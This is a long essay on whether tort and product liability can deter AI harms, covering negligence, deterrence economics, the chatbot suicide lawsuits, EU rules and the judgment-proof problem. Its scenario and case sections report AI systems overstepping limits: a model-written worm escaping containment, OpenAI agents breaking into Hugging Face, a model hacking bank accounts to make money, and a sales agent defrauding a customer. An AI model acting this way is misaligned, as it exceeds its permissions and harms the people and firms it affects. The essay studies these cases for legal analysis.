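# Liability after harm as a safety mechanism for AI, and why lawsuits may come too late for catastrophe

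## How tort and product liability work, and how they reach AI developers

Liability law lets people make a company pay for injuries that its AI systems cause. Most of this law is tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which an injured person can sue for compensation. Lawyers call such liability ex post, or liability after harm, because the company has to pay only after harm has occurred and a claim has succeeded. They contrast it with ex ante regulation, such as testing, licensing or reporting requirements, which binds a company before harm occurs.

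Lawsuits over past injuries can prevent future ones, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to avoid causing it. This is why liability comes up in debates about AI safety, particularly about frontier developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that train the most capable general-purpose models. In the United States, liability is also much of the existing law that governs these developers. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls the advance regulation of model development "anemic" and expects that, until this changes, the common law of torts, which judges make case by case, will largely govern the field. People disagree about how much of the incentive remains when the possible harm is a catastrophe, which could cost more than the company could ever pay and which no payment could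 undo.

### A negligence claim, step by step

Negligence, the ordinary tort, is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. It needs no special statute. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes tort as "ambient", meaning that it applies unless a law removes it, and no American law removes it for software. A claimant must prove duty, breach, causation and injury. According to an article in Lawfare, the standard of proof is that the claim is more likely true than not, which means a probability above 50 percent.

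Duty is usually easy to establish. Everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that this duty does not come from any contract. A developer owes it to everyone its work foreseeably puts at risk, including people who have never used the model. The duty is much narrower for purely financial loss and emotional distress, which matters for AI.

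Breach means falling short of reasonable care. Courts weigh how foreseeable the risk was, how grave the harm could be and how burdensome the missing safeguard would have been, in the summary that AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* gives of the test. Judge Learned Hand put these factors into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard. Under the Hand formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent when

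B < P × L

where B is the burden (the cost) of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. Suppose a 1,000-dollar fix would remove a 1 percent chance of a 500,000-dollar injury. P × L comes to 5,000 dollars, five times the cost of the fix, so a company that skipped it was negligent. Had the fix cost 6,000 dollars, leaving it out would have been reasonable, and the injured person would have had no claim in negligence.

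Courts seldom have numbers this precise, so they rely on proxies, the main ones of which Van der Merwe and colleagues describe. If the defendant broke a statute meant to prevent this sort of harm, the court will often treat that as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Departing from industry safety standards also counts heavily against a defendant. Complying with regulations helps a defendant, but it does not rule out negligence unless a legislature has decided that it should. Several frontier developers already test their models for dangerous capabilities and install safeguards against misuse, so a claimant could argue that a competitor that does neither is negligent.

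Causation has two parts. Factual cause requires that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. If a criminal would have written the same malicious program without the model, the developer's carelessness did not cause the damage. Proximate cause is a judgment about whether the injury is connected closely enough to the carelessness for liability to be fair, and it depends largely on whether the defendant could have foreseen that kind of harm.

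The last element is injury, and there is no claim without it. Nobody can sue over a containment failure that alarms everyone in the laboratory but injures no one.

### Strict liability and product liability

Strict liability is liability for harm caused, whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. One branch covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as using explosives in populated areas or keeping wild animals. American courts decide whether an activity qualifies by considering how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is to society and how common it is in the community. Frontier AI development has some of the features that favor strict liability, since very few firms do it and the risks could be unusually large. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it could conceivably qualify, but they caution that courts are reluctant to recognize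 new abnormally dangerous activities and typically decline to apply this kind of strict liability to a manufacturer once the dangerous object has left its possession.

Product liability is a separate set of rules that makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm from defective products. Lawyers distinguish three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect occurs when one unit departs from the maker's own design, such as a bottle with a hairline crack, and the maker is liable however careful its factory was. A design defect is present in every unit. Many American courts require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, which comes close to asking whether the maker was careless. Others ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Failure to warn covers missing or inadequate instructions about a risk, and courts again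 judge it mainly by what was reasonable. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore object to the common description of product liability as "strict". They call it a mix of standards, which varies considerably from state to state.

An AI model might have a manufacturing defect if an engineering error led the developer to release the wrong version to the public, one without its safety training. Most complaints about a model's behavior would concern its design, meaning the training methods and filters the developer chose for every copy.

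A claimant who wins receives compensatory damages, which are meant to cover the harm, including medical bills, lost earnings, repairs, and pain. Courts can add punitive damages to punish or deter, but American courts generally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil considers this restriction and the need to prove negligence the two main failings of current law in dealing with AI risk. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil proposes strict liability and wider use of punitive damages, but concedes that these proposals are much more controversial than the criticisms of current law.

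### The theory of deterrence

The economic case for liability generalises the Hand formula. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets it out with very little machinery. An injurer spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident causes harm h. The expected cost to society is

x + p(x)h

which is the money spent on care plus the harm that gets through anyway. Some level of spending, x*, makes this sum as small as possible. Up to that point another dollar of care saves more than a dollar of expected harm, and beyond it the extra care costs more than it saves.

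Under strict liability, the injurer pays for its own care and pays h whenever an accident happens. Its private expected cost is therefore x + p(x)h, the same sum, so it chooses x*. Negligence also leads the injurer to choose x* if courts set the standard of reasonable care there. The injurer gains nothing by spending more, because x* already frees it from liability. If it spends less, it is liable and again faces an expected cost of x + p(x)h, which is lowest at x*. The economist John Brown first proved this result in 1973.

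In the earlier example, a developer that leaves out the 1,000-dollar fix expects to pay 5,000 dollars in damages under either rule, so it buys the fix. It doesn't need to care about the victims, and no official has to know that the fix exists. In the negligence version of the model, no victim ever wins a lawsuit, because the threat of paying damages leads every injurer to meet the standard.

The two rules lead to different amounts of risky activity. Suppose that even after the fix, each deployment of the system carries a 0.2 percent chance of the same 500,000-dollar injury, which adds 1,000 dollars of expected harm. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing for these remaining injuries. It counts only the 1,000 dollars it spent on the fix, so it will go ahead with a deployment worth 1,500 dollars to it, although the full cost to society is 2,000. Under strict liability, it would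 also have to pay for the injuries, so it would not deploy. Shavell notes that this excess activity grows with the expected harm that remains after due care, so the choice of rule matters most for activities that are dangerous even when done carefully.

A similar problem arises with any precaution that a court cannot observe or evaluate. Shavell's longer *Liability for Accidents* (2005) gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. The 2008 survey mentions research and development, which is closer to the case of AI. A jury can find out whether a developer ran a standard safety test, but it will struggle to say how much the developer should have spent on inventing better ones. Strict liability avoids this problem because the court has to establish only the harm and its cause, and the developer weighs every kind of precaution for itself.

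A serious objection to strict liability is that AI development also benefits people who never pay the developer. The developer would have to pay for all the harm while receiving only part of the benefit, so it might withhold useful capabilities, such as tools that people need to defend themselves. Ramakrishnan gives this as a main reason for preferring negligence, under which a court can consider the wider benefits when deciding what was reasonable. The weight of the objection depends on how much risk remains when developers are careful, and the two camps start from different estimates of that risk.

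The injurer's expected costs also fall below society's when some injurers escape suit. If only one injured person in ten ever wins, the developer in the example expects to pay 500 dollars in damages, so it would spend more on the 1,000-dollar fix than it would save. Shavell's correction is to divide the harm, h, by the probability q that the injurer will face liability, so that damages become h/q. Damages for a 500,000-dollar injury would then be 5 million dollars, and the expected payment would return to 5,000. This is the economist's argument for punitive damages, and it does not depend on how blameworthy the defendant was. It does assume that the defendant can pay the larger sum. A defendant that cannot pay in full, which lawyers call judgment-proof, has too little reason to be careful.

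The model also assumes that companies judge their own risks correctly. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry about something like the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever has most overestimated the prize. The developers that expect the fewest lawsuits will release the most, and some of them will expect few lawsuits because they have underestimated the risks of their AI systems.

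Shavell finds compensating victims a weak justification for liability. By a number of estimates, lawyers, courts and the parties' time cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim, and ordinary insurance compensates people far more cheaply. On this view, if liability did nothing to reduce risk, it would be better to do without it.

### Three ways an AI model could cause harm

Van der Merwe and colleagues apply the doctrine to three hypothetical cases that test different parts of the law. In each case, they find it plausible that the developer would be liable under existing American law.

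In the "careless development" scenario, researchers assessing a new model prompt it to write a sophisticated computer worm. The worm exploits a weakness in the containment, escapes the test environment and damages property on millions of machines worldwide. Negligence fits well because the claimant can point to a specific containment measure that was inadequate. Product liability fits badly because the company had not sold or distributed anything. A claim based on abnormally dangerous activities is more likely to succeed here than in most AI cases, because the hazard was still under the company's control when it escaped. The scenario has since become less hypothetical. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026.

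In the case of autonomous misbehaviour, a user tells a model already on the market to make money, and it does so by hacking into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. The claimant would argue that the developer should have foreseen the possibility and guarded against it. If the model counts as a product, the claimant could also allege a design defect, since consumers plainly don't expect it to steal. But the loss is purely financial, and negligence law protects people against such losses only in narrow circumstances. In a 2026 article, Ramakrishnan considers a similar case, in which a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, and concludes that existing negligence doctrine would leave the customer with no claim against anyone. A human salesman would have committed fraud, but the model is not a legal person and cannot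 commit a tort, and the developer had no duty to prevent this kind of loss. Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black-hole problem" and wants courts to solve it by recognising a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. Other scholars would hold the developer liable for the model as an employer is liable for an employee, but Ramakrishnan thinks this approach has serious conceptual problems.

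In the misuse case, a company releases a model without carefully checking how criminals might exploit it and without reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, someone uses it to build a worm they could not have built without it, and the worm does millions of dollars of damage. The company can argue that the criminal caused the harm. American courts now tend to accept that defence only where the misuse was unforeseeable, and frontier developers will find it awkward to claim they did not foresee dangers that they and their own researchers have publicly described. But courts can interpret foreseeability flexibly. Some have shielded gun makers from liability for clearly foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad policy, while courts in other states have taken the opposite approach. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect courts to be similarly divided over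 AI.

In 2024 there was little if any case law on general-purpose models to check these predictions against. Courts have since begun to hear the first suits, mostly over chatbots and the suicides of their users. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024) covers the American doctrine at greater length. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey wrote it as a primer for developers and policymakers without legal training.

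### Whether a model is a product

Some claimants would not have to prove carelessness under product liability, so it matters whether product liability applies to AI. American law traditionally separates tangible goods from services. According to a Fathom article on developers' duties, negligence generally governs complaints about intangible services, while a stricter standard often applies to mass-produced objects such as toys and cars. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, likewise provides that services are not products.

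Software has features of both a product and a service. As in manufacturing, a company designs it once, copies it by the million and markets it for particular uses. But the customer often receives only access to software running on the company's servers. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* lists other difficulties that are worse for AI than for older programs. The system may change after release, leaving no fixed design to examine. Its workings are opaque even to its makers, and several companies may have contributed to the version that caused the harm.

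The best-known ruling for claimants is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal trial court in Florida let a product liability claim over a chatbot app go forward. The court treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its output. It did not hold that AI models in general are products, and it ruled at an early stage of one case. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues judged that the most common view was still that software is not a product unless it forms part of a physical one. In 2026, Ramakrishnan found that no state court had clearly resolved the question, which left ordinary negligence as the only liability that clearly applied to AI developers. The American Law Institute began a project in October 2024 to give courts guidance, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*,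 and Ramakrishnan is among its participants.

Even if courts treat AI models as products, product liability will leave large gaps. It applies to goods placed in commerce, and Ramakrishnan points out that much can go wrong with a model that nobody has sold. A developer may use the model internally, thieves may copy its weights (the numbers learned in training that make the model work), or the developer may publish the weights for anyone to download. These are among the most important routes to catastrophic harm, and plaintiffs would have to rely on negligence for them.

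### The European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 product liability directive, defines "product" to include software. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, a recital treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service from that date. Older products stay under the old rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring one under the new rules. That exception could soon cover many older AI models that developers revise every few months.

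A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after release. In some situations they must presume a defect, for example after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. The law firm Covington (2025) expects more claims as a result.

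Applying the directive to the three American hypotheticals shows its limits. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of non-professional data. Businesses whose machines the escaped worm wrecked would have to rely on other national law. Money missing from a bank account does not fit easily into any of these categories. The directive is more favourable to victims in cases of misuse, because the manufacturer of a defective product is no less liable when a third party's act contributed to the damage. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. A manufacturer also avoids liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while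 the product was in its control, unless the member state has removed that defence. Developers often learn what a model can do only after releasing it, so they may rely on this defence heavily.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion to the directive, an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have lightened the claimant's burden of evidence, let courts order AI providers to hand over evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed causation. The Commission approved the proposal's withdrawal in July 2025, and its notice, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), appeared that October.

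In a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for new liability legislation. According to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, Commissioner Jozef Síkela answered that national governments had been reluctant and that the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and the revised product directive already partly address the issue. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, had objected in an earlier interview that fines under that law punish infringements without compensating anyone. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants an act that also covers the testing and development of AI, according to Stanciuc, which would extend liability to the stage before any product exists.

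## Delay, and harm that money cannot undo

Years usually pass between a developer's careless decision and any payment for the resulting harm. By then the developer may have replaced the model that caused the harm, and no amount of money will repair some kinds of damage. Delay and irreparable harm have different causes, and only one has an obvious remedy, though critics of liability describe both by saying that lawsuits come "too late".

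### From injury to payment

An injured person, or the family of someone who died, begins by filing a complaint, generally within two years in California. The defendant then usually asks the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the law offers no remedy even if every allegation is true. If the judge refuses, the case moves to discovery, often the longest stage, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and produce witnesses for questioning under oath. The lawyers suing OpenAI over ChatGPT warned of "terabytes" of data in their petition in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). A trial follows, and the loser can then appeal if they have the money. The parties can settle at any point, and only about 1 percent of federal civil cases reach trial.

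For federal lawsuits that reach trial, the median time from filing to trial is roughly three years, according to the courts' statistics. An appeal adds most of another year. Mass litigation is slower, because thousands of claimants wait while a few test cases go first. In 2022, families began suing social media companies over harm to children. The first verdicts came in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026), and by then the federal courts had not tried any of the thousands of claims before them.

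The chatbot cases are the best available measure of how quickly this process works for AI. The table gives the dates for five of them. Most of the dates come from Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that brought the last four cases.

| Case | Harm | Suit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (suicide of a 14-year-old) | 28 February 2024 | October 2024 | 8 months |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* (suicide of a 16-year-old) | 11 April 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 4½ months |
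| Estate of Suzanne Adams v. OpenAI (killing by her son) | 5 August 2025 | December 2025 | 4 months |
| Gavalas v. Google (suicide of a 36-year-old) | 2 October 2025 | March 2026 | 5 months |
| Tumbler Ridge families v. OpenAI (school shooting) | 10 February 2026 | 29 April 2026 | 11 weeks |

People are therefore suing quickly, and more quickly as lawyers gain experience with these claims. The delay comes afterwards.

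*Garcia* has gone furthest. A federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed in May 2025, seven months after filing, and scheduled the trial for November 2026. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, almost two years after the boy's death, so no jury considered whether the app was defective or whether it caused the suicide.

*Raine* has moved more slowly. Lawyers in seven later cases asked the California courts to coordinate all the ChatGPT suits before one judge, which avoids duplicated work and inconsistent rulings. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines, whose case was the oldest, opposed it. On 3 February 2026 the court granted it for twelve cases and stayed them all, barring further motions over evidence or the adequacy of the complaints until a trial judge could take over. At a hearing in July, the plaintiffs' lawyers expected about two dozen suits to become 50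 or more, in litigation that could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, almost a year after the Raines sued, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side and told them to avoid "undue disagreement or delay" (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

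By 1 December 2026, nearly twenty months after Adam Raine's death, the proceeding had grown to 33 suits, and the lawyers were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Related cases elsewhere are also at an early stage. In April, a federal judge declined to pause a suit over the Adams killing that is proceeding alongside the state suit, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. In Florida, OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss a claim over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

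OpenAI's products changed substantially in the same period. The Raines' complaint concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, fourteen months after GPT-4. GPT-5 followed fifteen months later, nineteen days before the Raines filed suit. In February 2026, ten days after the court stayed the cases, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. By October it was rolling out a system of autonomous agents. If OpenAI keeps releasing a major model every fourteen or fifteen months, a case that takes three years to reach trial and another year on appeal will end when the model it concerns is about three generations old.

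### What settlements leave behind

A judgment can affect companies outside the case by showing them what a court will require. Only appellate decisions carry much weight here, because they bind lower courts, while a trial judge's ruling binds nobody outside the case. The ChatGPT petition itself includes a complaint about "a paucity of appellate authority". A settlement produces no ruling, and the parties often keep its terms confidential.

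Developers still lack clear legal guidance after *Garcia*. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) tells clients that the court treated the chatbot app as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The judge's order supports the first reading only in part, and no higher court will now review it. A developer designing a companion chatbot in 2026 could therefore get conflicting advice from two competent lawyers.

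Defendants also have some control over which cases produce law. The legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out in 1974 that a company facing many similar suits can settle the ones it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win, so that precedents gradually come to favor it. An individual family has no reason to turn down a good offer to help future claimants. Early settlement helps deterrence by making the company pay sooner, but it leaves the rules vague for everyone else.

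### The attorneys general

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed suit in June 2026, and on 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits that share long passages. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were not. The states also allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent.

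California followed on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta accused OpenAI of disregarding "red flags" and failing to keep its models secure, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the complaint calls the company a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety, and the usual remedy is a court order to end it. Oregon's suit over child safety, which Campbell's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* (2026) reported on 17 November, brought the total to at least eleven states.

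These suits matter here because a state can sometimes sue before anyone is harmed. Consumer protection statutes generally let an attorney general seek penalties and court orders over a misleading claim without proving that it injured any particular person. The October complaints cite the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and Iowa brings a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* dates the break-in to July 2026, so the states sued about three months later, over a harm that was small compared with what the same failure might have caused.

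Lawsuits filed quickly can still take years to resolve. Dozens of states sued Meta over its effects on teenagers in October 2023, and Meta's settlement came in August 2026. The new suits against OpenAI will go through the same stages in many courts.

### Two ways of being too late

In one sense, a judgment comes too late if developers have already replaced the product at issue. A court might decide in 2029 that GPT-4o needed better safeguards for suicidal teenagers, years after people stopped using it. The ruling would still compensate the family, and its reasoning might apply to later models with the same flaw, but it would not have guided the decisions developers made in the meantime. Faster courts or clearer statutes would reduce this delay.

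A judgment can also come too late because no court order, however prompt, could repair the harm. Death is the simplest example. Tort law deals with irreversible harm every day, and the prospect of paying for deaths still gives carmakers a reason to prevent them. Irreversibility does not by itself remove deterrence, but it does remove the chance to correct a mistake. Carmakers and courts learned from individual crashes which designs were dangerous, and improved them over decades while most people survived. An industry cannot learn that way from an event that kills a large part of the population.

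Some irreversible harms also keep growing after the developer has stopped. If someone used a model to make and release a contagious pathogen, an order against the developer would not stop the infections from spreading. Published model weights can also keep spreading. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, someone posted the weights on a public forum about a week later, and Meta's takedown requests could not recover the copies people had already made. A court that orders a company to stop distributing a file still has no practical way to make thousands of people in many countries delete their copies.

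A catastrophe might be so disruptive that the legal system would no longer function. Even Weil (2024), the most prominent defender of liability as the main instrument for governing AI, acknowledges this in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*.

### The expectation of paying

Weil responds to the complaint about delay by arguing that liability deters companies before harm occurs. Companies act on what they expect to pay, so "the expectation of liability, not the actual damage awards" has to arrive on time. A driver who fears a lawsuit slows down today, even if the lawsuit would take five years. Weil agrees that judges may develop the rules too slowly for AI and therefore wants legislatures to settle them before the relevant cases arise. For catastrophes that would leave no working court or no solvent defendant, Weil relies on heavier damages for smaller, related accidents.

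The chatbot cases offer some evidence that companies respond to lawsuits before a judgment. In September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls. That November, Character.AI, the company behind the app in *Garcia*, barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations. Neither company had lost a case. Regulators had also opened inquiries and parents had testified in the Senate, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to liability. The evidence is also weaker support for relying on lawsuits to prevent a catastrophe, because both companies made these changes after children had died.

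A simple calculation shows how much a delay weakens the incentive when a company does expect to pay. Money due in the future is worth less today, because a company can invest it in the meantime. If a company discounts at a yearly rate r, an award A that it will pay in t years has a present value of

A / (1 + r)^t

A claimant far back in the queue of a mass proceeding could plausibly wait eight years for an award. At an annual discount rate of 10 percent, the award's present value is about 47 percent of its face value. At 20 percent, a return that investors in risky young companies might well demand, it is about 23 percent.

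Whether a precaution still saves the developer money after a delay depends on how far its cost falls below the expected harm. In the earlier example, a developer facing a 1 percent chance of a 500,000-dollar injury expects to pay 5,000 dollars. An eight-year delay reduces that to about 2,330 dollars at a 10 percent discount rate and 1,160 at 20 percent. The 1,000-dollar fix still saves money at either rate. A 2,000-dollar fix saves money only at 10 percent, and a 3,000-dollar fix at neither, although it would prevent 5,000 dollars of expected harm. Delay therefore preserves the incentive to take cheap, obvious precautions but removes it for expensive ones. This is a problem for AI safety, because a developer can filter out known attacks cheaply but must spend heavily on research into how a model will behave in new conditions.

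Interest offsets part of the loss from delay. California adds 10 percent a year to unpaid judgments. In injury cases it also adds interest from the date of a formal settlement offer, if the defendant refused the offer and then did worse at trial. The interest is simple, so seven years of it would raise the award to 170 percent of its face value. Discounted over eight years, that comes to 79 percent at the lower discount rate and 40 percent at the higher. The federal rate after judgment follows the yield on one-year Treasury bills, which is usually much lower. In principle a court could fully offset the delay by multiplying the award by (1 + r)^t, which is about 2.1 or 4.3 in these examples, just as Shavell divides damages by the probability of liability. No court does this, and a jury would have trouble finding out which discount rate a company uses.

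Weil is mostly right about the arithmetic. An eight-year delay removes between half and three quarters of liability's deterrent effect, which is serious, but a good deal remains and legislatures could restore most of what is lost through interest. Weil's assumption that the rules are clear is weaker. More than two years after the first chatbot suit, American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product, and a developer that expects a favorable answer will lower its estimate of what it owes even before discounting for delay. Clear legislation would remove that uncertainty, but it would not address harm after which no payment could be made.

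### Why courts seldom act before the harm

If an award would come too late, a court might instead stop the dangerous conduct before it causes harm, though American courts can do this only in narrow circumstances.

A person who sues in federal court must have standing, which requires a concrete injury of their own. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and had sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The Supreme Court held that those 1,853 people could claim damages but the other 6,332 could not, because the company had not sent out their files and the risk that it might have done so was not a concrete harm. The same reasoning would bar a federal claim for damages over a containment failure that hurt nobody. Some state courts have looser standing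 rules, but negligence law would still require an injury.

The Court did leave room for injunctions, which are orders to do something or to stop doing it. A person exposed to a future harm may seek one if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". To get an injunction early in a case, the claimant must show that irreparable harm is likely and not merely possible (*Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, 2008). This test is poorly suited to catastrophic risk because it excludes improbable disasters, however large. Under the Hand formula, by contrast, a 1 percent chance of a trillion-dollar disaster would justify spending up to 10 billion dollars on a precaution that eliminated the risk.

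In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they said it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The trial judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, holding that a speculative fear of future harm does not give anyone standing to sue. The physics supported the defendants, and few people would want judges to stop research whenever someone imagines a disaster. But neither ruling depended on weighing a small probability against an enormous loss, and the accelerator was already running by the time the appeals court ruled. Some judges have been more flexible about standing. In a 1993 case about a radio tower that might worsen flooding, a federal appeals court in Chicago accepted that even a small probability of injury can be enough, though it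 refused the injunction.

Judges can act quickly when the threat is specific. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and would use it again to plan violence. OpenAI had suspended his account on 8 April, and she sued the next day. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give the woman's lawyers the chat logs by 17 April. It was easy to act early because the woman could name the person threatening her and the account he used, and blocking one account cost OpenAI almost nothing. A request to stop the training of a frontier model would instead involve an unknown danger to everyone, and granting it would cost the defendant billions of dollars.

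An injunction also requires someone outside the company to know about the danger. The Tumbler Ridge complaints allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the gunman's account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting, and that executives overruled staff who wanted to tell the police. Nobody in the town could have asked a court for protection from a threat that only OpenAI had seen.

Medical monitoring is the closest that tort law comes to paying for risk alone. Some American courts let people exposed to a toxic substance recover the cost of regular medical tests from the defendant who exposed them, before any disease appears. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the Supreme Court refused to allow a lump sum for such tests to a railroad worker who had breathed asbestos dust but was not ill, partly because tens of millions of people might bring similar claims. The case concerned a federal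 statute for railroad workers, and state courts remain divided. Even where courts accept the doctrine, it would be hard to extend to most AI risks. It requires an identifiable group with a known exposure and a test worth paying for, but the risk of an engineered pandemic falls on everyone and doctors cannot screen for it in advance.

A legislature could give public officials wider powers to go to court early. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* describes one attempt, California's SB 1047. The bill would have let the attorney general sue over carelessness that created an imminent threat to public safety and ask for a court order to stop the use of the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

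### Irreversible damage and the speed of adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly a society should adopt a new technology when the harm may be irreversible. Each sector of the economy chooses when to switch from an old technology to a new one that is more productive and improves faster. At first, nobody knows whether the new technology can cause a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to go back and will have to live with the damage.

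Waiting has a value in this model because people learn as time passes. Let μ be the initial probability that the technology is dangerous, and suppose that a dangerous technology produces a disaster at an average rate of λ per year. After t years without one, the probability that it is dangerous falls to

μe^(−λt) / (1 − μ + μe^(−λt))

Suppose a new technology has a 20 percent chance of being disastrous (μ), and that a disaster, if it is coming, arrives at a rate of 0.1 per year (λ). Ten years without a disaster reduce that 20 percent to about 8 percent. A sector that waited gave up some output, but it can now adopt the technology with much less chance of getting stuck with a harmful one. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should ideally begin slowly and accelerate as confidence grows.

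They also find that faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly when the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. Rapid progress then raises what a society stands to lose by being stuck with a harmful technology. It also makes the output lost by waiting small compared with what a safe technology would produce later. This goes against the common argument that a more promising technology should be rolled out faster, though the result would not hold if the damage stayed the same size as productivity rose.

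Private companies in the model adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. A company that bore all of it would choose the right pace without any regulator, which is the same conclusion Shavell reached about care under strict liability. How well liability works in the model therefore depends heavily on whether companies are responsible for the entire loss, including the loss to people who can never go back. When companies escape part of it, a uniform tax on using the technology helps but is generally not enough, because the danger differs between sectors and a rate that suits advertising would be too low for biotechnology.

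The case for waiting weakens if people discover a technology's dangers mainly by using it, because a slow rollout would then also slow learning. AI developers often say they release models gradually to find failures while they are small. Lawsuits over small failures could add to what everyone learns from them, if the cases end publicly before developers have widely deployed the next models.

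## Harm larger than the developer can pay

In the models of Shavell and of Acemoglu and Lensman, liability leads a company to the right decision only if the company bears the whole loss. But no court can collect more than the defendant has. A company that would lose everything in a $10 billion accident has nothing more to lose in a $200 billion one, so the additional harm doesn't affect its decisions. This is called the judgment-proof problem, and it can affect even a company that is financially healthy today and has always paid its debts, if it couldn't pay for the worst accident it might cause.

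### Shavell's model

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the standard analysis. It adds one element to the basic theory of deterrence: the injurer's assets, y, which are smaller than the harm, h. Society still wants to minimize x + p(x)h, but a strictly liable injurer loses y in an accident, not h, so it minimizes

x + p(x)y

The injurer spends too little on care because it counts only a fraction of the harm it prevents, equal to its assets divided by the total harm (y/h). If it has 5 billion dollars and could do 200 billion dollars of damage, that fraction is one fortieth, so a precaution is worth buying for the injurer only if each dollar spent prevents at least 40 dollars of expected harm. Shavell finds that injurers with more assets take more care, and that an injurer with few enough assets takes none.

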